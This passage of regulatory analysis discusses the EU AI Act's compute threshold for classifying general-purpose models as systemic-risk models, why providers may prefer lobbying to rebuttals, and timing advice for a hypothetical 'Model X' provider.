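three years later. A threshold meant to catch everything as dangerous as the models of 2023 would have to fall below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify ordinary general-purpose models. A threshold meant to catch only the current leaders would have to follow their compute, which has probably risen. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so it supports the second aim. Anyone who is more worried about absolute danger than about rank will find that answer unsatisfying.

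No single compute threshold can separate the leaders from the followers, because the two groups overlap in compute. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so it could combine a higher threshold with a capability test that catches efficient models below it. That would come close to what the filter's supporters want. The February note gives the systemic-risk criteria low priority, which suggests that a change to the threshold alone is more likely in the near term, if any change comes.

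The review also discourages rebuttals, because companies can lobby for a higher threshold instead. Lobbying lets them share the cost with the whole industry, and they never have to call their models weak. A company that contests its classification has to pay for the tests, expose its weaknesses and set a precedent that its competitors can use. As long as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP seems possible, many providers will prefer to comply and wait.

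Model X's provider should file its rebuttal as planned rather than wait for the Commission to raise the threshold. The notification is due in mid-March 2027. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in mid-January, it couldn't take effect before mid-April, or mid-July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. If the threshold later rises above 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider should ask the Commission to confirm in writing that Model X no longer counts as a model with systemic risk, because the Act doesn't specify what happens to models already classified under a lower threshold.
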